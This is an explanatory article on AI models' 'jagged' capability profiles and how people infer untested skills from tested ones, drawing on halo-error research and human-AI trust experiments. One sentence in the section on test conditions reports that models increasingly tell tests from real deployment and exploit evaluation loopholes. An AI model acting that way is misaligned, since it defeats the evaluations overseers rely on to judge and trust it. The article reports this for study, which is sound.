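# How evaluators judge an AI model's untested skills from its tested ones

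## What does it mean to judge an AI model's untested skills from its tested ones?

Large language models, the artificial intelligence (AI) systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can attempt far more tasks than anyone can test. People who use a model, check its work or design tests for it therefore judge its untested skills from how it does on the tasks they have seen. This works reasonably well for judging humans, because a person who is good at some tasks tends to be good at others. It is riskier for AI models, since a model may do expert work in one area and fail at something most people would find trivial.

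Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI and former head of self-driving technology at Tesla, gave an example in a 2026 talk at the venture capital firm Sequoia. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released that year, could reorganize a 100,000-line program or find security flaws that the software's own makers did not know about. Yet, according to the software company MindStudio's account of the talk, the same model advised walking to a car wash 50 metres away, which would leave the car at home. Someone who had watched the model reorganize the program would have had little reason to expect that advice. The example is not evidence about the newer models Anthropic has since released.

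An *evaluator* is anyone who judges what a model can do, such as a user, an overseer of its work, or a designer of tests. Ideally the evaluator would have the model's *capability profile*, meaning how well it performs on each of many skills, rather than one overall score. A profile is *jagged* when its highs and lows do not match what humans find easy or hard.

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a paper from Google DeepMind, build the human comparison into the measurement. For each task they take the model's score, subtract the human average, and divide by the human standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread:

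z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

They cap the result, for instance at 3 standard deviations in either direction, so that one task at which machines vastly outdo people does not outweigh the others. Their worked example is Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. On the AIME, a mathematics contest, it scored 13.20 against a human average of 6.24 and a standard deviation of 3.5, which puts it 1.99 standard deviations above the average. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8 points, which puts it 1.02 standard deviations below. These scores place it in roughly the top 3% of people on the AIME and the bottom 16% on ARC-AGI-1.

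How jagged a model looks depends on which people it is compared with. Morris and colleagues treat the contest's entrants as experts, and the same model would presumably look even more jagged against the general public. They also point out that humans are uneven. By their definition, jaggedness is unevenness of a kind that a human observer would not expect, so a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people counts as smooth, as does one that beats people by the same margin at everything.

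Profiles also change from one release to the next. Gemini 3 Pro, the successor, scored 2.29 and 0.47 on the same two tests. Morris and colleagues summarize a profile with a "jaggedness index", the standard deviation of its z-scores, which for two tasks is half the gap between them. The index fell from 1.50 to 0.91, which shows how quickly an evaluator's knowledge of a particular weakness can become outdated. The paper offers these figures only as an illustration, and two tasks cannot show that models in general are becoming less jagged.

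An evaluation's *coverage* is the share of decision-relevant skills or tasks that it tests. The evaluator has to infer how well the model would do on the rest. Coverage depends heavily on who drew up the list of skills or tasks. Morris and colleagues note that the leading frameworks in cognitive psychology have about ten to twenty top-level categories, while a US government database of occupations has 232 work activities and its European counterpart has about 14,000 skills. Ten well-chosen tests might touch every category in a ten-category framework but less than 0.1% of the European list.

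### Where jaggedness comes from

Researchers knew that the tasks machines find difficult differ from those people find difficult long before they called AI abilities "jagged". In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that high-level reasoning took machines relatively little computation and low-level perception a great deal, a pattern now called Moravec's paradox. It suggested a rule of thumb, which was to reverse the human ordering of difficulty. "Jagged" describes abilities that follow no such rule. The word entered the discussion in September 2023, when a paper on an experiment with management consultants described a "jagged technological frontier", where AI does some tasks easily but can't do others that seem about as difficult.

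Karpathy's phrase "jagged intelligence" followed on 25 July 2024, in a post of that title. He observed that the best models of the day could solve complex mathematical problems but could still fail to say which of 9.11 and 9.9 is bigger. They could identify thousands of species of dogs or flowers but could not tell whether two circles overlap. *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) credits Karpathy with coining the phrase. However, O'Toole (2026) showed in a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list that Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consultants paper, replied to Karpathy within three minutes to point out the earlier phrase, and Karpathy acknowledged that he might have come across it.

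By February 2026 the term had appeared in official documents. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped prepare, uses it for systems that answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count the objects in an image, reason about physical space, or recover from basic errors in longer pieces of work.

Karpathy's main explanation for this unevenness is that developers train models hardest on tasks whose answers are easy to check. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The model must be able to restart the task easily, and success must be automatically measurable, as when computer code passes or fails its tests. Karpathy wrote in a November 2025 post, which MarketNews reprinted, that models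 improve quickly at such tasks, possibly beyond the level of top experts, but lag behind at creative work, strategy and anything that mixes real-world knowledge with common sense. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, he describes capabilities that "spike" near the checkable domains.

The other proposed cause is uneven training data. *Jagged Intelligence*, an online summary of Karpathy's views, relays an anecdote about OpenAI's models improving sharply at chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to Karpathy, the improvement came largely from someone at the company adding a lot of chess data, though it looked like a benefit of making the model larger.

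These are explanations after the fact from a well-placed observer, and checkability cannot be the full explanation. MindStudio attributes the car-wash failure to the lack of any training signal for advice about washing cars, but the question has a right answer that a program could check. The ARC-AGI puzzles on which Gemini 2.5 Pro fell below the human average also have checkable answers. The models seem to have lacked enough training on questions of that kind. Karpathy's own summary of the talk, also on MarketNews, ties jaggedness to both how verifiable a task is and how much attention it gets in training. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, another account of the talk, explains that the two are connected because checkable domains attract more of the training effort.

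If this is roughly right, performance on one task would predict performance on another mainly when similar training had improved both. How alike the tasks look to a person would matter much less. This makes prediction harder for outside evaluators, who usually do not know what a developer trained on.

Researchers disagree about whether the pattern will last. Karpathy wrote in 2024 that he did not think the failures were fundamental, and attributed them mostly to models' poor knowledge of their own abilities. Morris and colleagues call jaggedness a structural property of current architectures and scaling methods. Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, has said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that the problem is very fundamental; the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes the remark in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026). The Gemini figures show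 that a particular weakness can disappear within one generation, but they don't show whether new weaknesses keep appearing elsewhere.

### Three inferences that people run together

Suppose a firm reads that a model scores 95% on a test of school mathematics and decides to use it for bookkeeping. That decision depends on three inferences, and any one of them can be wrong even if the other two are right.

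One inference is from the test items to the skill they sample. GSM8K, a widely used benchmark (a standard set of test questions), has over eight thousand elementary-school word problems, and a high score is supposed to mean that the model can do elementary-school mathematics. Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Mitchell describes two ways it can fail. First, the questions may have been in the model's training data. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. Second, the model's success may depend on the wording. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to word problems, such as a remark that five of the kiwis somebody had picked were smaller than average, and in 2025 reported that every model they tested did substantially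 worse. In both cases the score overstates even the skill the test is meant to measure.

Judging a model's bookkeeping from its school mathematics means inferring one skill from another. Even a perfect measurement of the mathematics would not measure the bookkeeping. The inference is justified because models that are better at one tend to be better at the other. Evaluators often rely on such correlations when they test people. A bar exam tests only part of what a lawyer does, but it is useful because people who pass tend to have other abilities as well. Mitchell warns that the predictive value of such exams may not carry over to models, because it depends on the candidate not having memorized large parts of the internet. Scores on different AI benchmarks do correlate across models, so her further claim that in AI, unlike in humans, one skill does not predict similar ones is too strong as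 stated. The useful questions are how strongly skills correlate and for which pairs.

Finally, the firm assumes that a model which can keep books under test conditions will do so in its own office, with badly scanned receipts and colleagues who give vague instructions. Mitchell cites a neural network that classified photographs of skin lesions accurately but was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because doctors' photographs of malignant lesions often included one. Its accuracy on photographs without rulers is therefore in doubt. Tests can also understate what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a test may miss a dangerous capability. Ordinary users may get less out of a model than its benchmark scores suggest because they do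 not know how to prompt it. Morris and colleagues suggest comparing a model's abilities as measured by benchmarks with its abilities as users perceive them. A large gap might mean that people have trouble using the model, or that the benchmark tasks do not represent real ones.

Criticism of AI testing is easier to assess if the reader separates two inferences, the first from a test score to the tested skill and the second from that skill to an untested one. Mitchell writes that benchmark performance rarely predicts real-world capability, but much of her evidence, the leaked questions and reworded problems, concerns the first inference. It is good evidence that scores can mislead about the tested skill, but it doesn't show how far a properly measured skill predicts another.

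### Halo error and true halo

Psychologists have studied how people infer one quality from another when rating others for more than a century. In 1920 Edward Thorndike published *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, which examined army officers' ratings of their men on qualities such as intelligence, physique, leadership and character. If the officers had judged each quality separately, some pairs of ratings should have been closely correlated and others hardly at all. Thorndike found the correlations "too high and too even", with figures including .51, .58, .64 and .67, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that two ratings rise and fall together exactly. He concluded that the officers had formed a general impression of each man as good or poor and let it influence every rating. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, describes the same effect in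 terms of liking, with judges rating people they like high on every favourable ability and people they dislike low on all of them.

When applied to AI, *halo error* means rating an untested or separate skill too high because the model is strong elsewhere, and the *reverse error* means rating it too low because the model is weak elsewhere.

Thorndike's argument that the correlations were "too high" assumes that there is a correct level. Intelligent soldiers may really have been better leaders, on average, and an officer who noticed this would have given correlated ratings without making any mistake. In *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993) raised the same objection to most of the research that had followed. They argued that every major element of the traditional view was wrong or problematic: that halo error was common, that it came from the rater, that it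 inflated correlations and that it did harm. Studies had failed to separate the illusory part of a correlation from the real part, and Murphy and his colleagues proposed a moratorium on using measures of halo as outcomes in applied research.

*True halo* is the part of the correlation between ratings of different skills that reflects a real correlation between the skills. *Halo error* is the part that comes from raters exaggerating that correlation. *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error* (Solomonson and Lance, 1997) tested whether the amount of true halo is related to the amount of halo error, and found no relationship. So an evaluator cannot guess how much raters exaggerate from how closely the skills are really linked.

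Later work suggests that real correlations between skills and halo error are both large, at least in ratings of employees. Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005), in *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?*, pooled 90 years of studies. After they removed halo error and three other sources of measurement error, a *general factor*, a single statistical dimension shared by all the ratings, still accounted for 60% of the variance. Employees who are good at one thing do tend to be good at others. But halo error had also inflated the correlations, by 33% when supervisors did the rating and by 63% when colleagues did, so a real correlation of .45 would appear as about .60 in supervisors' ratings and .73 in colleagues'. These results support Thorndike's claim that raters exaggerate, as well as Murphy and colleagues' point that a high correlation does not prove it. The percentages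 do not carry over to AI models.

A low correlation between ratings doesn't prove that raters are free of the halo effect. Some studies found that ratings of different qualities correlated less than the qualities themselves did, which looked like a negative halo. *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* reanalysed two of these studies and found that the pattern can appear when raters exaggerate how closely the qualities are related but also rate inaccurately, because inaccuracy lowers the correlations.

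Inferring one AI skill from another is a halo error only where the evaluator's belief exceeds what the real correlation supports. Suppose that a model is 2 standard deviations above the average model in coding, and that coding and legal drafting correlate at .6 across comparable models. If the relation is roughly linear and the evaluator knows nothing else, the best estimate for drafting is .6 × 2, or 1.2 standard deviations above average. Expecting 1.2 is therefore not an error, but an evaluator who expects 2 has made a halo error of 0.8. The reverse error occurs when a model is 2 standard deviations below average in coding and the evaluator expects its drafting to be just as bad. The correlation has to be measured across AI models, since the correlation among human programmers and lawyers could be quite different.

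A single bad surprise does not show that an evaluator reasoned badly. With a correlation of .6, actual drafting scores would spread around the estimate with a standard deviation of .8. If they follow a normal curve, about one model in fifteen with that coding score would be below average at drafting. An evaluator who expected 1.2 would be wrong about that model but would still have reasoned correctly. Likewise, the advice to walk to the car wash does not show that anyone who trusted Opus 4.7 made a halo error. To show that, one would need to know how confident they had been and how often models that good at code get such questions right.

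## Do people treat an AI's skills as one general ability?

Several experiments have measured what people infer from a model's answers, which we need to know before we can say that evaluators exaggerate the links between its skills. The results suggest that people distinguish between an AI's skills, and that one answer on one subject usually doesn't change what they expect on another. But people expect an AI's abilities to be more uniform than a person's, and when one automated aid proves unreliable, they tend to lose some trust in the others. Most participants were students or members of the public. The language models in the two main experiments date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are evidence about human judgment rather than about what AI can do now.

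### What people infer from a single answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how a person who has seen a model answer one question changes their belief about its answer to another. They call the rule that people follow the *human generalization function* and write it as:

b(x | x′, f)

Here f is the model, x′ is a question whose answer the person has seen, and x is a question whose answer they have not seen. The function gives the probability, in the person's opinion, that the model will answer x correctly. Before seeing any answer the person already has a belief, b(x | f), so the effect of the answer is the difference between the two:

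Δ = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

Suppose someone gives a model a 60% chance of answering a chemistry question correctly, sees it get a biology question wrong, and lowers the estimate to 45%. Then Δ is −15 percentage points. If people thought a model had a single ability and quickly revised their opinion of it, Δ would differ from zero for almost every pair of questions. If they judged each skill entirely separately, Δ would be zero unless both questions drew on the same skill.

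The researchers took 16,347 questions from two widely used benchmarks. MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects such as mathematics, literature and law, supplied 57 tasks. BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles chosen because language models did poorly on them, supplied another 22. Respondents from the online panel Prolific each worked through 15 pairs of questions. For each pair, they estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered the other, and could then revise their estimate. The survey did not name any model.

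In a pilot with random pairs, most pairs changed nobody's belief, so Vafa and colleagues collected the data in seven stages. After each stage they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change beliefs, and they drew most of the next stage's pairs from the top tenth of its predictions. As a result, the data contain many more changes of belief than a random sample would. The full dataset has 18,972 examples, including a final test set of 492 pairs, each judged by at least eight people.

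People revised their beliefs in partly predictable ways. Given one test pair that changed beliefs and one that did not, BERT ranked the first higher about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simpler predictor that used only whether the model got x′ right scored 60%, and adding whether both questions came from the same task raised this to 69%. So the subject of the questions matters to people, but much of what they respond to is in other features of the wording.

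Wrong answers changed people's beliefs more often than right answers did. Vafa and colleagues ran their trained predictor on 10,000 random pairs, and the average predicted probability of a change was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. The survey responses showed the same pattern. Both figures are probably too high for random pairs, because the predictor learned from a sample with unusually many changes, so the difference between them is more informative than either figure alone.

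This gap does not have to mean that people are prejudiced against AI. Someone who gives the model a 70% chance on x′ expects a right answer, and so learns less from one. If their beliefs are consistent, their possible revisions have to average out to zero in advance:

0.7 × (rise after a right answer) = 0.3 × (fall after a wrong answer)

A wrong answer should therefore lower their belief about x by 7/3 (about 2.3) times as much as a right answer would raise it. A larger revision is presumably also more likely to show up in a survey. People who initially expect a model to be right more often than wrong should react more to its failures than to its successes, whatever they think of AI.

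Failures may also affect beliefs about a wider range of subjects than successes do. After a right answer, knowing whether the two questions in a pair came from the same task was enough to rank a pair that changed beliefs above one that did not 68% of the time. After a wrong answer, the figure was 56%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. People may credit the model mainly with that kind of task when they see a success, but start to doubt it more generally when they see a failure. The evidence is only suggestive, because the test set was small and its pairs came from the two extremes of the predictor's ranking.

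Difficulty also seems to matter. The fitted model predicts that a right answer to a basic question about colour will do little to raise people's confidence that the AI can answer a complex chemistry question, but that a wrong answer is more likely to change their confidence. One respondent explained a revision by writing that the AI "had a problem with an easy question". This looks like *human projection*, the assumption that what makes a task hard for humans also makes it hard for AI.

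### How a more capable model can do worse

These beliefs matter because people use them to decide which tasks to give a model. A benchmark takes the set of questions as fixed. If p(x) is the share of the test that consists of question x, and t(x, f(x)) is 1 when the model's answer is correct and 0 when it is wrong, the model's score is:

Σ p(x) · t(x, f(x))

When a person picks the questions, the shares depend on what that person believes about the model. Vafa and colleagues write these shares as h(x | f), which makes the score:

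Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

A model can now lose points in two ways, by being unable to answer or by leading people to ask it the wrong questions.

Their example has two models that can both answer every arithmetic question. The weaker model can do nothing else. The stronger one can also answer every question in multivariable calculus but none in single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. The stronger model therefore does at least as well on any fixed test. But suppose a user tries out each model before deciding what questions to give it. The user correctly concludes that the weaker model can do only arithmetic, gives it only arithmetic questions, and gets only correct answers. The user wrongly concludes that the stronger model can do all of mathematics. If the user gives it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable questions, it gets two thirds right.

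The stronger model still gives more correct answers in total, so whether the user is worse off with it depends on how harmful mistakes are. Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind, and each correct answer adds 1 to a model's value to the user while each wrong answer subtracts α. The weaker model is then worth 100 and the stronger one 200 − 100α, so the stronger model is the worse choice whenever α is greater than 1.

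Vafa and colleagues also prove that a better model can score lower than a worse one if users choose certain questions. This holds for any two models where the better one correctly answers every question the worse one does, the better one gets at least one question wrong, and the worse one gets at least one right. In the proof, a hypothetical user gives the better model only a question it gets wrong and the worse model only a question it gets right. Real users are unlikely to choose so badly, and the proof does not show how often the better model scores lower.

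To estimate that, the researchers needed to describe how cautious a user is. A user who believes that the model has probability b of being right expects to gain b by delegating the question and to lose α(1 − b). Delegating is worthwhile when b is at least α(1 − b), which rearranges to:

b ≥ α / (1 + α)

If a mistake is as harmful as a correct answer is useful, α is 1 and the user should delegate at 50% confidence. The threshold rises to 90% if a mistake is 9 times as harmful, and to 99% if it is 99 times as harmful.

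Vafa and colleagues then scored eight language models on how well people's beliefs matched their actual answers. For each pair of questions, the score gives credit for the person's confidence if the model got x right, and α times as much credit for the person's doubt if the model got x wrong. The researchers divided the total by the highest possible score, so that it runs from 0 to 1. Five of the models did as follows:

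| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.390 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the best score at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, leading them to use the models too widely when mistakes have serious consequences.

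The evidence for this reversal is weaker than it sounds. The gap between GPT-4 and the best model is only 0.013 at the 99% threshold, compared with 0.103 between the best and worst models at 50%. The researchers estimated the scores from 500 sampled pairs of questions and gave no margins of error. At the 99% threshold, the score also depends almost entirely on the questions that a model got wrong. A score of 0.38 or 0.39 then means that people would have given the model, whether GPT-4 or Alpaca, a little over a 60% chance on those questions. Someone who insists on 99% confidence would not delegate a question at 60%. The score uses people's belief whether or not it passes the threshold, so it does not simulate what cautious users would do.

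Vafa and colleagues estimated people's beliefs about GPT-4 rather than asking the respondents to judge it. They used BERT to predict whether seeing a given answer would change someone's mind, then filled in the size of the belief from survey averages for right and wrong answers. A model that gets more of the x′ questions right will therefore receive higher estimated beliefs, even for the questions it fails, which probably explains much of GPT-4's low score. When the researchers scored the models with weighted cross-entropy instead, GPT-4 was still the best of the eight at the 95% threshold and came last only at 99%.

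The study contains clear cases of people wrongly inferring one skill from another. Llama-2 (70B), a model from Meta, correctly tracked the positions of players in a football puzzle but failed a puzzle with almost the same wording. It also answered an economics question that required a calculation but failed at basic arithmetic. Survey respondents who saw a correct answer to the first question in each pair became more confident of a correct answer to the second.

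In a smaller experiment, Vafa and colleagues tested whether people generalize more accurately about other people than about language models. They collected answers to school chemistry questions and logic puzzles from 15 people and from language models. When respondents judged a person's answers, that person's accuracy on the next question rose with the respondents' confidence. The relation was less clear for language models, so respondents' inferences worked better for people, at least on these two tasks. Respondents were not told which answers came from people and which from models, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have expected something different of an AI.

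### Expecting an AI to be more even than a person

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), Kelly, Kumar and colleagues gave each participant a partner and told them whether it was an AI system or another person. In January 2023, 203 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions, with four sets each on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After every set, participants estimated their own score and their partner's. Two thirds of them then saw both actual scores. Participants could earn a bonus of up to $2 for accurate estimates of their partner's score.

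The human partners' scores came from the five best and five worst performers in a pilot study. For each topic, the researchers ran several language models of the time and picked ones about as accurate as the human partners. Participants therefore saw roughly the same performance whether they judged an AI or a person, so differences in their estimates had to come mainly from their beliefs about AI and people.

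Participants who got no feedback estimated that an AI partner had scored 3.0 points more than they had, out of 12, but that a human partner had scored only 0.8 points more. Feedback reduced the difference but did not remove it. After 16 sets, participants with a high-scoring partner still rated the AI about 0.6 points above an equally accurate person, and those with a low-scoring partner rated it about 0.2 points above.

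To find out whether participants saw one ability or several, Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that explains a score by the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of the questions. They applied it to the estimates, so that it described *perceived* ability and difficulty. In the one-dimensional version each partner has a single ability:

expected score depends on (partner's ability − difficulty of the set)

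In the multidimensional version the partner has four abilities, one per topic:

expected score depends on (partner's ability in this topic − difficulty of the set)

Even the one-dimensional version can explain why everyone expects lower scores in mathematics, since the mathematics sets may look harder, but not why one participant thinks their partner is strong in mathematics and weak on cities while another thinks the opposite about their own partner.

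The researchers fitted both versions to the first part of each participant's estimates and tested them on the last four. For AI partners, the multidimensional version gave the participant's estimate an average probability of about 18% (a geometric mean), compared with 16% for the one-dimensional version and 8% for random guessing among the 13 possible scores. The multidimensional version also did better for human partners. People evidently did not judge an AI by a single level of ability, although the modest improvement suggests that a single level captured much of what they thought.

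The multidimensional version also estimates how strongly the four perceived abilities correlate. The correlations were higher for AI partners than for human ones, even among participants who had seen scores after every set. The partners' true abilities were about equally correlated in both cases. Kelly and colleagues call the tendency to see an AI's abilities as more closely linked a "general intelligence" bias.

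These correlations are calculated across participants, so they are high when the people who rate their partner's art history highly also rate its mathematics highly. That could happen because each participant thinks an AI's skills go together. It could also happen because some participants are more impressed by AI in general and rate every skill higher. This second effect is probably weaker when the partner is a stranger with an ordinary first name, because people probably vary less in how impressed they are by such a stranger.

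How participants' estimates changed over the rounds gives some support to Kelly and colleagues' interpretation. After the first round, participants with a low-scoring AI partner lowered their estimates by a similar amount in all four topics. This made their estimates for mathematics and video games less accurate, because on average they had already been underestimating the AI there. By the last round, the estimates differed more between topics, but still much less than the true scores did, and they still clustered around the partner's overall average. This is what one would expect if people applied bad news about one topic to the rest.

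One possible reason for the more even estimates of an AI's skills is that people rely less on their own experience when they judge an AI. Participants who thought they had done badly on a set lowered their expectations of a human partner much more than their expectations of an AI. People who find some topics harder than others have a reason to expect a partner's skills to be uneven too. If they set that experience aside when judging an AI, their estimates would be more even.

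The experiment was limited to trivia, where people may expect a computer to be able to look everything up. The AI partner was also not always one system, since the researchers could use a different language model for each topic to match the human scores. The study therefore shows that people expected an AI's skills to be more even than those of a person with a similar record, but it does not measure how even any single model's skills are.

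### One unreliable aid among several

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, asked a similar question long before language models. An operator may have several automated aids, some more reliable than others. *Component-specific trust* means that the operator's trust in each aid depends only on that aid's record. *System-wide trust* means that a failure in one aid also lowers trust in the others.

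The earliest results suggested that people trust each part of a system separately. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes experiments from the early 1990s in which John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurization plant with three subsystems. One subsystem sometimes failed, and people's trust in it could change without affecting their trust in the other two.

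In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009), 36 participants steered a simulated drone while watching two gauges, each with its own automated aid. Although one aid was more reliable than the other, participants seemed to combine their experience with both into one estimate of the whole system's reliability.

With only two gauges, a bad aid makes up half of the system, so its effect on the overall impression might not be surprising. Later experiments made the bad aid a smaller part of the system by adding gauges. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) reports that the effect persisted with four gauges when participants had no other task to distract them. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013)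 describes an experiment with eight gauges, in which one aid was 70% reliable and the other seven were perfect. Participants still relied less on the perfect aids, and the effect was larger when the faulty aid gave false alarms than when it missed real failures.

Jackson (2026) also found this pattern in a master's thesis at Old Dominion University, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*. Participants monitored two drones while also managing a collision-avoidance aid. When one drone was unreliable, they trusted and used the other, perfectly reliable drone less.

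Rice and colleagues also found that distrust can spread to devices with quite different functions. They asked 94 people to imagine a flight and 120 others to imagine a trip in a rental car. Some participants in each group, chosen at random, read a version with a fault, in which the plane's oxygen masks dropped by mistake or the car's low-fuel light came on with a nearly full tank. These participants reported less trust in other equipment too, such as the plane's landing gear or the car's brakes, than people who read the same story without the fault. Participants who said they felt negatively when automation fails tended to lose more trust in the unaffected devices. Age, gender and income did not help predict this loss of trust.

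These people may not have been making a mistake. A false alarm in the cabin may be a sign that the airline maintains its planes badly, which would be a reason to worry about the landing gear. The gauge experiments are better evidence of error, because the aids were independent and participants could see how each one performed. Even in those experiments, people usually still distinguished between the aids. Lopez and colleagues describe the typical result as a "pull down", in which people lose the most trust in the faulty aid but also some in the reliable ones.

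People's stated trust can also differ from their behaviour. Lopez and colleagues had 82 students control the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, at first with perfect automation and then with one room's automation only 60% reliable. Among students who used a single voice assistant, trust changed for all four rooms, while those who had a separate voice for each room lost trust only in the faulty one. But both groups reduced their use of the automation only in the faulty room. Jackson and Tunstall and colleagues did find spillover in behaviour, but a survey of trust alone could exaggerate the practical effect.

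These experiments apply only partly to language models. Nearly all of them concern how a bad aid lowers trust in good ones, so they provide less evidence about the opposite error, in which a good aid makes people trust a bad one. The aids were also separate devices, whereas a chatbot presents all its skills under one name and in one voice. This should make people more likely to treat its skills as one general ability. Doing so should also be more reasonable for a chatbot, because one model's skills come from the same training.

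### Carrying a belief from one task to the next

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested this question by having 240 American participants use a single AI assistant for three tasks in random order: spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel, and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers so that it was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. In each of the ten trials per task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer, saw the correct answer, and then estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

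Participants who finished one task 10 points more confident in the assistant started the next about 3 points more confident, or about 4 points in a simpler analysis. This is well short of the full 10 points that would carry over if they treated the assistant as having one general ability. They also adjusted their starting beliefs for the task, revising them upwards by about 7 points for travel and 9 for pictures compared with grammar.

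If an AI's skills are correlated (true halo), success at one task is some evidence about the next, and a carry-over of 0.3 might even be too small. Biswas and colleagues are therefore too strict when they regard any carry-over as irrational because a rational user would start afresh with every task. The scripted accuracies in this experiment were unrelated across tasks, but participants could not have known that when they began a new task.

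The cause of the relation is also uncertain. People who like AI may finish one task and start the next with a high opinion of the assistant, even if the first task did not change their expectations. The researchers adjusted for differences between participants, but this may have removed only part of the problem. A better test would use the accuracy that participants actually saw, since the random order of the tasks determined it. The paper reports inconsistent results for this test. It finds no significant effect when actual accuracy replaces stated belief (a coefficient of 0.018), but also says that actual accuracy predicted the next starting belief when the analysis left stated belief out. Until this inconsistency is resolved, the study is fairly weak evidence that performance on one task changes expectations about another.

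The study is more convincing on how slowly people learn within a task. After each answer, participants revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only by about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. This fits Kelly and colleagues' finding that estimates of an AI's separate abilities were still too close together after 16 rounds of feedback.

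An assistant that can do more things does not automatically seem more intelligent. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, showed 270 Reddit users an assistant that either only summarized a post or also tagged its topic and checked its facts. People who saw all three functions rated the assistant as more versatile, but not reliably as more intelligent. They had little information about how well it performed any of the functions, so the result is about the range of an assistant's skills, not its success at them.

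Biswas and colleagues used scripted answers and Mao and colleagues used outputs prepared in advance, so neither of these 2026 papers measured beliefs about a current model in live use. Vafa and colleagues expect the human generalization function to change as people get to know language models better, so the results from 2023 and 2024 may not describe today's users.

### Can both findings be right?

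Vafa and colleagues' findings seem at first to contradict those of Kelly and colleagues. If people believed that an AI has something like general intelligence, they should learn something from each answer about how it would do on every other question. But for most random pairs of questions, seeing the AI's answer to one didn't change people's beliefs about how it would do on the other.

The two findings are compatible if people start with a firm opinion of AI. Suppose someone thinks a model has one general ability and will get 70% of questions right on any subject, and is as sure of this as if they had already seen it get 35 out of 50 right. One wrong answer lowers their expectation to 35 out of 51, or 68.6%, which is too small a change for most people to bother moving a slider. But after 50 answers, only 20 of them correct, their expectation for every subject falls to 55 out of 100. The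 same person would appear never to generalize in Vafa and colleagues' survey, but would appear to have a general intelligence bias in Kelly and colleagues' experiment, where each partner answered 192 questions.

Other differences between the studies support the same conclusion. Vafa and colleagues' respondents judged an unnamed model and may have imagined a new one for each pair of questions, which would have given them no reason to form an overall impression. Kelly and colleagues' participants had the same partner throughout. The "general intelligence" bias is also relative to how people judge other people, a comparison that Vafa and colleagues' main survey did not include. People could expect an AI's skills to be only loosely related and still expect a person's skills to be even less related.

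A single general ability does not fully explain people's expectations, however. If it did, a wrong answer in chemistry would lower expectations about a sitcom question as much as about a metabolism question, but Vafa and colleagues found that the subject makes a difference. Kelly and colleagues' multidimensional model also fitted better than the version with a single ability. Most likely, people have a general impression of an AI, which changes slowly, and adjust it somewhat for particular subjects. No experiment has yet tested this explanation directly.

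A suitable experiment would show people series of 1, 10 or 50 answers, for example, all in one skill, and ask after each series what they expect in several other skills. If people have a firm general impression, their expectations in the other skills should barely change after one answer and change together after fifty. If they keep skills separate, those expectations should not change, however many answers they see.

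The researchers would need to decide at random whether each participant sees mostly right or mostly wrong answers. Differences in participants' enthusiasm for AI could then not explain the result, though they might explain Kelly and colleagues' correlations and Biswas and colleagues' carry-over. The skill the AI is good at should also vary between participants. Grammar was always the weak task in Biswas and colleagues' experiment, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a bad record from people's ideas about grammar. Telling half the participants that the answers came from a person would show whether participants generalize more about AI than about people.

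Even this would show only how much people generalize. To find out whether they generalize too much, the experimenters would have to use real answers from many current models to measure how closely those skills are correlated across the models, then compare the correlations with people's expectations.

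## Do people expect AI to fail where humans would fail?

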